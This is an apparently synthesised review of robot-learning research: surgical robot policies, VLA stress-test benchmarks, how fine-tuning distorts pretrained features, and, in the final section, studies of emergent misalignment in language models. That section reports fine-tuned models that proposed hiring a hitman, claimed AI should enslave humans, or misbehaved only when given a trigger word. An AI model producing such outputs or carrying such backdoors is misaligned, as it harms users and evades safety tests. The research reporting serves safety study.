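ACT completed 3 of 10 whole sutures in the first trial but 0 of 20 in the second. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The researchers attribute the decline to worn instruments, whose cables no longer moved the tips quite as before, and to replacement wrist cameras with slightly different optics. The second trial also varied the position of the pad and the robot, which the first had kept fixed. If the researchers' explanation is right, it counts in favour of GR00T-H, since hospitals routinely wear out instruments and replace cameras. However, a hospital could record new demonstrations after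 each change, and the trial did not test whether that would have restored ACT's performance.

Another problem with the data-efficiency result is that GR00T-H's post-training data already included *SutureBot* recordings. A copy fine-tuned on a third of them may therefore have learned from the rest during post-training. Its 47% result shows that surgical post-training can replace some fine-tuning, but not how well GR00T-H would perform with two hours of demonstrations of an operation that was absent from its earlier training.

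The strongest evidence for surgical post-training comes from comparing GR00T-H with its base model on three robots. This comparison did not include ACT. The two models moved blocks between pegs on Versius and picked up a needle on Virtual Incision's MIRA after fine-tuning on only 22 minutes of data. Across these robots and the da Vinci Research Kit, GR00T-H performed better overall (p < 0.001).

The two studies' results on domain post-training therefore conflict, and the studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. GR00T-H was trained on roughly 30 times as many hours of surgical data as the gallbladder version of π0, and its data included suturing and came from many robots instead of one. Nobody has trained a compact network like ACT on the same 601 hours, so GR00T-H's advantage could come almost entirely from the surgical recordings rather than from the web images and household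 robot data used to train its base model.

### From single steps to a whole operation

Nelson's team also tried GR00T-H on pork belly with the skin on, which is closer to a patient than silicone. They divided a suture into 29 steps and ran each one 10 times. GR00T-H picked up the needle and tightened the knots every time, but held the wound open in only 4 of 10 attempts. It cut the thread in 2 of 10 attempts on one cutting step and 3 of 10 on the other. Its average success rate was 64%.

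That is not a 64% chance of finishing a suture, because each step started afresh and a real suture needs all 29 in a row. If every step succeeded 64% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of completing the sequence would be:

0.64²⁹ ≈ 0.0000024

This is about 1 in 400,000. If the success rate varied between steps but had the same average, the product would be even smaller. A robot would need to succeed at each step about 99.6% of the time to finish nine out of ten sutures.

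Assuming that subtasks succeed or fail independently is crude, but it roughly fits the first trial. Multiplying ACT's four subtask success rates (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9) predicts that it should finish 26% of sutures, and it finished 3 in 10. Errors can carry over from one step to the next, as when a robot grips the needle at a poor angle and then has to drive it through tissue, which would lower the completion rate. A robot that detects its mistakes and tries again could finish many more sutures than this calculation predicts.

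In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system with that ability for part of a gallbladder removal. As in *SutureBot*, one network processes the camera images and sends short written instructions to a second, which moves the arms. An instruction can be the next step or a correction, such as moving one gripper to the left. To teach recovery, the team put the robot into failed positions, such as a missed grasp, and demonstrated how to correct them.

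The system completed all 17 steps of clipping and cutting on eight pig gallbladders it had not seen before. In one video on the *SRT-H* project page, the robot aims a clip at two tubes at once before a correction directs it to a single tube. Eight successes in eight attempts are consistent with a true completion rate as low as 63%, but a system that succeeded at each step only 64% of the time would almost never complete all 17.

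*SRT-H* is a narrow model. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that it was trained on about 17 hours of recordings of this one procedure. Its small image and text encoders were pretrained, but it has no large vision-language backbone. People still loaded clips and changed tools, and the robot took about 41% longer than an expert surgeon. It operated on tissue outside the body, which did not bleed or move with breathing, though the system also worked when the team added red dye to imitate blood.

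A narrow system had the best completion rate in these surgical trials. This does not settle whether narrow systems outperform generalists, because Kim's team did not test a generalist on the gallbladders and, according to Haworth's group, the gallbladder task requires less dexterity than suturing.

### Ordinary arms and simulated surgery

If π0 did badly at suturing because the surgical robot was unfamiliar, it should do better on a more conventional machine. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, provide something close to that test. Their robot was an inexpensive open-source arm doing an assistant's job, which is to grasp the loose thread after each stitch and hold it taut while the surgeon works. They recorded 160 demonstrations on a silicone pad and gave each model 20 attempts:

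| Model | Blue surgical drape | Cluttered background |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 50% | 10% |
| Diffusion Policy | 65% | 10% |
| SmolVLA | 65% | 40% |
| π0 | 75% | 50% |

ACT and Diffusion Policy were trained from scratch, and the other two models, including π0, are fine-tuned generalists. π0's lead over ACT could be due to chance in the tests with the drape that appeared in all the demonstrations (p = 0.19), but probably isn't in those with the drape removed and the room visible (p = 0.014). Diffusion Policy made no coherent attempt at the task in 90% of its trials in the cluttered setting, whereas when the generalists failed, they mostly misjudged the distance to the thread.

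π0 also needed less data, reaching 65% with only 64 demonstrations. In a small trial with a surgeon sewing a practice pad, it handled 23 of 25 stitches, helped by a surgeon who could nudge the thread a few millimetres as they would for a human assistant.

These results support the idea that pretraining helps when the robot resembles those in the pretraining data, but they don't prove it, because the task was also simpler, the dataset was less than a tenth as large, and Wang and colleagues kept π0's vision-language backbone frozen. Freezing it may have preserved the model's ability to cope with new surroundings. The same choice could help explain why GR00T-H withstood a change of lighting that made the fully fine-tuned π0 fail.

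Simulated surgery gives a bleaker picture of generalists without surgical post-training. Sun, He and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVLA-Bench*, fine-tuned four of them on eight tasks and ran 50 trials of each:

| Simulated task | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up gauze | 36% | 76% | 78% | 0% |
| Pick up a needle | 2% | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| Cauterise a target | 76% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
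| Pick up gauze among similar objects | 8% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| Pick up a needle among similar objects | 2% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Clip the correct vessel | 72% | 6% | 14% | 10% |
| Pick up an object and place it | 0% | 56% | 12% | 0% |
| Place gauze on a bleeding site | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

None of the generalist models picked up a needle in more than 10% of attempts. The researchers attribute this to the needle's thin, curved shape, which made it hard for the models to learn how to turn the gripper, and to the narrow endoscopic view, which makes depth hard to judge. They didn't test a narrow model such as ACT, so the results don't show whether one would have done better.

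In one of their side experiments, SmolVLA never picked up the gauze when it had learned that task alongside two others, but succeeded 82% of the time when trained on gauze alone. Small pretrained models can evidently lose a skill when they share their capacity among several, so a hospital that wants only one skill may do better to fine-tune for it alone.

*Surgical WAM* (2026), another simulation study, suggests that surgical data can help even without recorded robot movements. One model first learned to predict what happens next in surgical video, then received the same amount of fine-tuning as π0.5. It beat the other models on three of four tasks and scored 64% on a two-handed peg transfer, nearly double π0.5's score. π0.5 averaged 22.3% over the four tasks.

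### Autonomy in the operating theatre

Researchers usually grade surgical robots on a scale from Level 0, no autonomy, to Level 5, full autonomy. At Level 1, the surgeon steers throughout and the robot only assists, for example by steadying the movement. At Level 2, the surgeon hands over a defined task, such as a row of stitches, and the robot carries it out under supervision. At higher levels, the robot does progressively more of the planning and makes more of the decisions.

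Nelson and colleagues place the surgical robots in clinical use at Level 1, since they depend almost entirely on a surgeon at the controls. Researchers are aiming for Level 2 or above with systems such as ACT and GR00T-H, but on practice pads and dead tissue. Kim's team describes its result as autonomy at the level of a surgical step, which is well short of a whole operation. GR00T-H cannot detect torn tissue, a broken instrument or a patient who moves. NVIDIA's model card limits GR00T-H to research and development and rules out patient care.

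*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a learned policy that removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits. The policy also made the cut, using electrosurgery, which severs tissue with a high-frequency current. The surgeon placed the instruments, pressed a key to indicate the next phase and could take back control at any moment. In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed over one arm in an awkward joint position, and a separate check on the joint limits stopped the robot before the policy could act. Three successes in four animals, all on a single day, are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

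## Stress tests of pretrained robot policies

Real trials are too slow to test a robot policy under every change of lighting, camera and starting position, but a simulator can run thousands of attempts. In a typical stress test, researchers take a policy that does well on a benchmark, change the conditions and measure how far its success rate falls. They change one factor at a time so they can attribute the fall to that factor.

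Many of these tests build on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Leading policies complete more than 95% of the standard versions, so their scores differ little until conditions change.

### LIBERO-Plus, factor by factor

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten VLAs under seven kinds of change. These are the success rates for five of them:

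| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | π0-FAST | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 85.5% | 95.2% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 4.3% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 24.8% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 63.3% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 73.0% | 59.1% |
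| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 67.7% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 75.8% | 25.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 70.3% | 34.3% |

π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs its actions as compressed tokens. Moving the camera or the arm's starting pose did the most damage, and both happen in practice, for instance when a surgeon hands over an arm in an awkward position. Newer models have the same weak points. *Dynin-Robotics* (2026) reports 85.0% for its model after a change of wording, 59.8% after a change of camera and 48.2% after a change of starting pose. Camera position was also the hardest change for both policies in *Rewiring Semantics, Dynamics, and Control* (2026), one of which was π0.5.

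Some of the robustness came from wrist cameras. OpenVLA-OFT performed much better with one when the main camera moved. When the researchers blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. An engineer can fit a wrist camera to a robot that runs either a narrow model or a fine-tuned generalist.

Adding extra objects to the table had little effect on several models, but moving the target object had a large effect. Fei's team concluded that the models had partly memorised where the objects were.

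Rewording the instruction lowered the models' success rates by 25 points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven, but this was not because they understood the instructions well. When the researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate hardly changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks and fell substantially only on the long ones. When they asked for a different object in a familiar scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success rates fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. In LIBERO the scene often reveals the task, so a policy can score well without using the instruction. A hospital or factory that wants to redirect its robots by voice would have to test that ability separately.

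A policy that makes little use of an instruction's meaning can evidently still fail because of the instruction's wording. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs under 22 perturbations, one of which adds irrelevant clauses to the instruction. A single added clause cut OpenVLA-OFT's success to under 1% of its usual rate, while five of the other models kept 60% to 73% of theirs.

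Fei's team also tested pairs of changes. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither of two changes, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one of them, and s₁₁ the rate with both. If the changes acted independently, each would scale the success rate by its own factor:

s₁₁ = s₁₀ · s₀₁ / s₀₀

A policy might succeed 97% of the time normally, 80% under one change and 60% under another. If the two changes acted independently, it would succeed about 49% of the time under both. Fei and colleagues' interaction measure is negative when the actual success rate is lower than the rate expected under independence. It was consistently negative for OpenVLA-OFT, so testing one factor at a time probably overstates how well a policy will do when several change.

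Further fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations generated in altered scenes raised its overall score on the benchmark from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose. The extra demonstrations contained the same kinds of change as the test, so these gains may not extend to unanticipated changes.

### Two papers called RobustVLA

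Two research groups have used the name *RobustVLA*, and both studied noise in a robot's actions as well as in its observations. In the first *RobustVLA* paper, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0 under 17 perturbations of images, instructions, surroundings and actions. The models were most sensitive to perturbed actions. Action noise equal to 2.5% of the largest permitted value cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and at 5% π0 failed completely. The researchers attribute this sensitivity to compounding error.

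The ranking depends on how one compares different kinds of noise. Guo's team expressed each kind as a percentage of its maximum, but a 5% error in a movement could be a much larger disturbance than a 5% error in a pixel's brightness. Chen's group chose a separate scale for each kind and got a different ranking. Their models kept 61% of their usual success on average when the actions were disturbed, compared with 54% to 56% when the images, the instruction or the robot's readings of its own position were disturbed.

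Delay was the most damaging action fault in *LIBERO-MOR*. When commands arrived five steps late, every model's success rate fell by more than half. Large models cause some delay themselves because they take longer to compute than small narrow models. In *TBD-VLA*, Lee, Kang and Kuo (2026) found that a four-step delay cut their model's success on LIBERO from 97.7% to 72.3%. Success recovered to 93.2% when the model computed its next actions while the robot was still carrying out the last ones.

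π0 was the sturdiest of the three models in Guo's tests, 27.9 points ahead of OpenVLA and 5.1 ahead of π0-FAST. LIBERO-Plus puts the last two in the opposite order, with 61.6% overall for π0-FAST and 53.6% for π0, so the lead depends on which changes a benchmark includes. The two models also share a backbone, which means that the gap between them says little about the value of web pretraining.

Guo's team then fine-tuned π0 against the worst noise they could find. In simplified form, training minimises:

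L(A) + λ · max L(A + δ)

L is the usual training loss, A the demonstrated actions, δ a small disturbance and λ a weight. For each example, the algorithm searches for the δ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the policy to reduce that loss. It also trains the policy to give the same actions when an image or instruction is altered but keeps its meaning. Success across the 17 perturbations rose by 12.6 points. On a real arm with 25 demonstrations, the new policy beat ordinary π0 by 65.6 points under four types of perturbation. An engineer could train a narrow policy in much the same way.

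The second *RobustVLA*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), makes a VLA more robust through reinforcement learning in a noisy environment. The authors prove a bound on how much worse a policy π can do than an expert π*:

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ C · H · L_r · L_f^H · (ε + Σδᵢ + λ·ε_s + σ√d)

J is the expected reward, H is the number of steps and C is a constant. L_r measures how sharply the reward responds to small differences, and L_f measures how much the physical system amplifies them at each step. The brackets contain the policy's initial error ε, the size δᵢ of each training update, the sensor noise ε_s and the action noise σ, and d is the number of action dimensions. The policy's sensitivity, λ, is how sharply its actions change when its observations change. The method penalises high sensitivity and large updates.

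If L_f is only 1.05, the factor L_f^H is about 130 after 100 steps. This is a worst case, but it shows why small disturbances matter more in long tasks. The bound applies to both narrow and general policies. Broad pretraining could help by lowering λ if it supplies image features that barely change when the light flickers or the camera picks up noise.

### What pretraining contributed

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, tested this on a real arm by adding noise to its camera images. They gave copies of a 1-billion-parameter model different pretraining, then fine-tuned each on the same demonstrations. VLA pretraining used about 33,000 short clips of robot movements, with images and a description such as "lower the object". Language-action pretraining used the same clips without the images, so the model had to predict each movement from the words and the arm's own position. Each copy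 had 40 attempts with noise, split between pressing a button and placing a drink:

| Robot pretraining | Ordinary images | Noisy images | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 27.5% | 55% |
| VLA | 52.5% | 42.5% | 81% |
| Language-action | 90% | 67.5% | 75% |
| Both, mixed | 82.5% | 70% | 85% |

Under noise, the model with language-action pretraining clearly outperformed the one without robot pretraining (p < 0.001). But noise lowered both models' success rates by 22.5 percentage points, so most of the advantage came from being better at the tasks to begin with. The model with VLA pretraining lost only 10 points. It succeeded 17 times under noise, compared with 11 without robot pretraining, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24). It also did worse on one of the two tasks, pressing the button in 4 of 20 noisy attempts compared with 8 without robot pretraining.

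Lin's team removed the images because of an earlier test, in which they gave a VLA an instruction to move one way and an image from a recording of the opposite movement. The VLA moved in the instructed direction in 35% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 98% when the image matched the instruction. The 35% result is consistent with the blank-instruction results in LIBERO-Plus.

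A much larger comparison comes from Lee and colleagues, who ran TBD-VLA on the 10,030 tasks of LIBERO-Plus with and without pretraining on about 160,000 robot recordings:

| Change | Without robot pretraining | With robot pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 29.4% | 87.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 62.9% | 60.4% |
| Wording of the instruction | 52.1% | 77.4% |
| Lighting | 89.4% | 95.8% |
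| Background | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Image noise | 61.7% | 89.9% |
| Object layout | 79.0% | 84.4% |
| Average | 66.2% | 83.5% |

Pretraining made a large difference when the camera moved, probably because the recordings came from many laboratories with cameras in different places. It made no difference when the starting pose or background changed. The versions with and without this pretraining both began with a web-trained backbone, so web images alone were evidently not enough for a new viewpoint, though they may have helped with lighting. On a real arm, even the pretrained version failed all 20 attempts to transfer liquid when the camera moved.

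Policies can also score well without robot pretraining. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) reports that policies with no robot pretraining had the best LIBERO-Plus average in each of the three groups of models it compares. These policies start from large vision-language, video or image models and are trained with an extra "foresight" objective.

These experiments all keep the web-trained backbone, so they measure what robot data adds to an already broad model and can't show how a fully narrow model would have done.

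### How fine-tuning can undo it

Pretraining only helps if its effects survive fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) explains why they may not. The argument is easiest to follow in a simple network that computes f(x) = v·Bx, where the matrix B turns an input x into features and the "head" v turns those features into an output. Pretraining supplies a good B, but v starts from random values.

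1. On a training example with correct answer y, the network's error is e = v·Bx − y. Because v is random, e is large at first even if the features are good.
2. Fine-tuning reduces the error by changing both parts. The change in B is proportional to −e·v·xᵀ.
3. The features of another input z therefore change in proportion to xᵀz, which measures how much z overlaps with x. Features of inputs like the training data move, while those of very different inputs stay almost where they were.
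4. The head adapts to the features that moved. When an unfamiliar input arrives, the head receives features in their old form and may produce the wrong output.

A lower learning rate does not prevent this. Freezing B and training only the head does prevent it, but then the features cannot adapt to the new task, and accuracy on familiar inputs suffers. Kumar's group recommended training the head first and then the whole network. With this order, e is already small when B starts to change, so B changes little. In their experiments, this method gave better accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

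Robot models have a similar structure. π0's action expert starts from random weights, and its early errors can alter the web-trained backbone in the same way. But a VLA is far more complicated than f(x) = v·Bx, so researchers had to check whether this happens in VLAs too.

Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, found that after direct fine-tuning on robot data, the image encoders of OpenVLA and π0 separated ordinary photographs into categories less cleanly than before. The researchers combined three remedies: they kept a frozen copy of the image encoder beside a trainable one, wrote the robot's actions as strings of digits so that the language model could use what it had learned from text, and mixed questions about images into the robot training data.

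In simulated scenes with new backgrounds, lighting and cameras, the remedies raised OpenVLA's success rate from 52.4% to 76.6% and π0's from 53.2% to 59.9%. These figures mix robustness with general improvement. π0 also gained about 7 points in familiar scenes, so the new conditions still lowered its success rate by as much as before. The results for the frozen encoder separate the two effects more clearly. Adding it to the other two remedies barely changed OpenVLA's success rate in familiar scenes (78.2% to 78.5%) but raised it from 73.1% to 76.6% in altered ones. The remedies also slowed the models. On the team's old graphics cards, π0's time per prediction rose from 0.73 to 1.70 seconds.

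*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tries to protect the backbone earlier, by mixing image captions into the robot pretraining data. Its model scored 82.6% on LIBERO-Plus, 7.6 points more than a model from the same backbone family that went straight to fine-tuning. The higher-scoring model was also trained on more robot data, which could account for part of the gain.

Some of the lost robustness may be easy to restore. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, found that π0.5 succeeded more than 93% of the time under new lighting, textures or image noise, but only 48.5% of the time from new camera positions. They suspected that it could still do the tasks and that the new viewpoint had merely shifted its image features. To test this, they froze the whole model and rescaled the features F:

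F′ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β

γ and β are lists of 2,048 numbers each, and ⊙ means each feature has its own multiplier. Training only these 4,096 numbers, with one new demonstration per task, raised the success rate to 87.1%. Adding 4.7 million adjustable parameters inside the image encoder raised it to 90.8%, about the same as a standard fine-tuning method that trains 467 million.

This supports the team's diagnosis, at least for cameras. If fine-tuning had destroyed π0.5's ability to do the tasks, such a small correction could not have restored it. However, the method requires someone to notice that the camera has moved and record new demonstrations. The paper also doesn't test it on changed starting poses, which caused equally severe failures in LIBERO-Plus.

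### Simulators and the missing narrow models

Simulation is best for comparing a policy with itself under different conditions. Chen's group ran 93,800 attempts, matching each disturbed run to an undisturbed one, which no hospital or factory could do with real machines. But a high score in LIBERO is weak evidence of general skill. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) checked five benchmarks for four problems and found several of them in LIBERO. The four problems were tasks that a policy can solve through shortcuts, differences too small to be statistically significant, gradual overfitting to the test, and results that depend on where the training data came from.

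Simulated changes are also milder than many real ones. LIBERO-Plus has no tearing tissue or stretched cables. A lighting change there lowered π0's score by about 15 points, but in the suturing trial a different lamp stopped it from picking up a needle at all. These benchmarks also count only whether the robot finished the task, so an unsafe run can still count as a success.

Few of these benchmarks include a well-tuned narrow model, which is their biggest limitation for choosing between narrow and general models. All ten models in the original LIBERO-Plus study were VLAs, as were all seven in *LIBERO-MOR*. *Dynin-Robotics* does list the narrow Diffusion Policy, but it scored 76.1% on the ordinary LIBERO tasks, against 98.1% for the paper's own model. With such different scores on the ordinary tasks, even a stress test of both models would be hard to interpret.

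The closest comparison with a narrow model comes from Li and Zhang's camera test, where they quote results for two policies trained from scratch on top of a pretrained image encoder that specialises in 3D geometry. From new viewpoints, these policies succeeded 77.9% and 82.6% of the time, far more often than π0.5 before its correction and somewhat less often than π0.5 after it. For a fixed task, a good image encoder may therefore provide much of the robustness that people expect from a full generalist.

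A direct comparison would not be hard to set up. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained ACT and Diffusion Policy alongside SmolVLA and π0.5 on a low-cost arm, using one open-source toolkit that supports all four. Fei's 20,000 varied demonstrations would be a good training set for the same comparison under stress, but the team trained only a VLA on them.

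## Experiments on behaviour that spreads beyond the fine-tuning task

If the emergent misalignment seen in language models also occurs in robots, a company that fine-tunes a generalist model on bad examples of one job would have to check how the robot behaves on other jobs. Almost all the evidence so far comes from models that answer in text.

### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. The requests were ordinary, but every answer was code with a security flaw and no comment pointing it out. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

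The researchers then asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, scored each answer for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Some answers included advice to hire a hitman or claims that AI should enslave humans. With GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate was about 50%.

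Three control groups helped to narrow down the cause:

- Some models learned from secure code instead.
- Some learned from the same insecure code, but the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class.
- Some learned to comply with harmful requests, a procedure known as jailbreak fine-tuning.

None of the comparison models became misaligned in the same way. The second group was trained on the same code as the misaligned models, so the flaws alone can't explain the effect. Betley's team suggests that apparent intent matters, because secretly adding a flaw to someone else's program implies malice, unlike writing one for a lesson.

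The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, while the jailbroken models complied with them but gave normal answers to other questions. A test of refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment. The team also trained models that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a trigger word, which an ordinary test would be unlikely to include.

The 20% figure depends heavily on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers picked the eight questions because they produced interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Betley and colleagues caution that their tests may not predict practical harm.

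### Wrong advice and biased image descriptions

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested subjects closer to physical work. They used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired the questions with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. When the model trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

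Training on subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than training on obviously wrong ones. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which excluded absurd answers, because models trained on obvious errors gave more of them. Even so, training on errors that a reviewer would easily overlook was no safer than training on obvious ones.

The team also mixed good and bad answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it took 75% bad answers. These are not safe limits, because other researchers have altered models' behaviour with much smaller amounts of planted data.

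Repair looked easy by comparison. Wang's team fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code in 35 small steps, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on good health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%. The team tested the repair only on this model. Their paper gives the number of examples needed as 120 in one place and 200 in another. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

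Robots also process images, so results from vision-language models are more relevant to them. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from the same Google family as π0's backbone. Their training data paired photographs of faces with racist answers to questions about the people shown. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains only a small correction to it:

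W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. A higher rank r allows fine-tuning to change the model more. The researchers then tested the model on everyday photographs and on general questions without images:

| Rank of the correction | Misalignment with images and text | Misalignment with text only |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39.1 | 1.2 |
| 128 | 70.7 | 41.2 |

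The original model scored 1.4 on the image tests. Scores are average ratings out of 100 for the worst of three answers, so a score of 71 does not mean that 71% of answers were harmful. At rank 8, a text-only safety check would have found almost nothing wrong. However, the training data also combined images with text, so the gap between the text and image results may show only that the image tests were more like the training data.

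Repair worked much less well here than in Wang's experiment. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 harmless examples from another field lowered the image score from 71 to 41. Gulati and Raval also report that 10% harmful data was enough to produce a score of 39.12 ± 1.51, but they give the same score and margin for the rank-8 model trained on 100% harmful data. One may be a copying error, so the 10% result is weak evidence.

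### Competing explanations

Wang's team explains the effect by a "persona" that the model picked up in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into many separate features, and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning. The most influential one was usually most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The team then changed its strength directly:

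h′ = h + s·v

Here h is the model's internal activity, v is the feature's direction and s sets the size of the change. The original GPT-4o gave misaligned answers when s was positive, and the misaligned models gave fewer when s was negative. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour. On this account, web text contains many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the training loss by making bad advice more likely, but it also brings out the character's other habits.

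Soligo and colleagues also argue that different harmful datasets push a model in nearly the same internal direction. If so, one detector or correction might work for all of them. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that this holds only for similar datasets. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

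Li's team argues that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, in which the model applies what it learned to similar prompts. They measured how far a prompt x lies from the training data as:

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

In this formula, h(x) is the original model's internal activity on the prompt and μ is its average activity on the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers averaged −0.73. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers, and the researchers could estimate this before any harmful fine-tuning. But they averaged results over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer with the best correlation, so predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate.

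Format mattered as well as content. When the team rewrote harmful advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the effect fell by 52.5% on average. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, which crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. For example, a model trained to give harmful medical advice was more likely to give harmful financial advice than to write a harmful medical summary.

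Li and colleagues reject the persona account, partly because models instructed to act evil showed no consistent link between distance and harm. That conclusion seems too strong. A character adopted on instruction may not behave like a feature strengthened by training, and the objection doesn't explain Wang's steering experiment. The two accounts are also compatible, since fine-tuning could strengthen a persona that appears mainly on prompts close to the training data.

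For robots, the difference would affect how much a company has to retest. If bad demonstrations strengthened a general persona, any of the robot's jobs could suffer. If the effect spread only to similar situations, engineers could retest mainly the tasks with movements and instructions like those in the demonstrations. Askin's results suggest that they should consider what the robot does as well as the objects it handles.

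### Disputed results and model size

*An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026) challenged the robustness of these findings. Rao, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned, as expected. About 40 safe examples then seemed to repair it, and it stayed aligned during the second round of risky advice.

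This apparent immunity came largely from answer length. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the team matched their lengths, the repaired model could become misaligned again. The team still observed emergent misalignment, so the result mainly undermines claims of quick and lasting repair. A company shouldn't assume that a few hundred good examples will permanently fix a model, although the result doesn't directly refute Wang's repair, which used different data.

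Model size also matters, though how much depends on the data. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and tested each with 240 unfinished sentences. Only two became misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. When they used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned, and severity still rose with size (correlation 0.90). Because even the smallest model was affected, small size may not protect the VLAs used in robots, which typically have a few billion parameters.

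Test questions about harm resemble reckless medical advice more than insecure code, which probably explains some of the difference. Gulati and Raval's 4-billion-parameter model also became misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful image data, so a small backbone does not guarantee safety.

### Defences during training

The simplest defence is to stop training early. With insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein found that most models learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task skill. With medical advice, avoiding misalignment this way always meant losing more than 10% of the skill. Early stopping can help when the unwanted behaviour is a side effect of learning the task, but not when the task itself teaches something close to that behaviour.

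A customer who fine-tunes a model through a company's online service may not be able to save intermediate versions of it. For that case, Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 3% of the usual learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Other defences change the training objective or the data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared four:

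- penalising the model when its output probabilities move away from those of a safe reference model
- penalising changes in its internal features
- steering it with an "evil" persona vector during training, so that the weights have less reason to learn the persona themselves
- mixing in examples from a general instruction dataset

Mixing in general examples worked best overall when the team chose examples on which an aligned and a misaligned model differed most in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Some robot developers already mix questions about images into robot data to protect general knowledge, but that does not show that doing so would prevent harmful movements.

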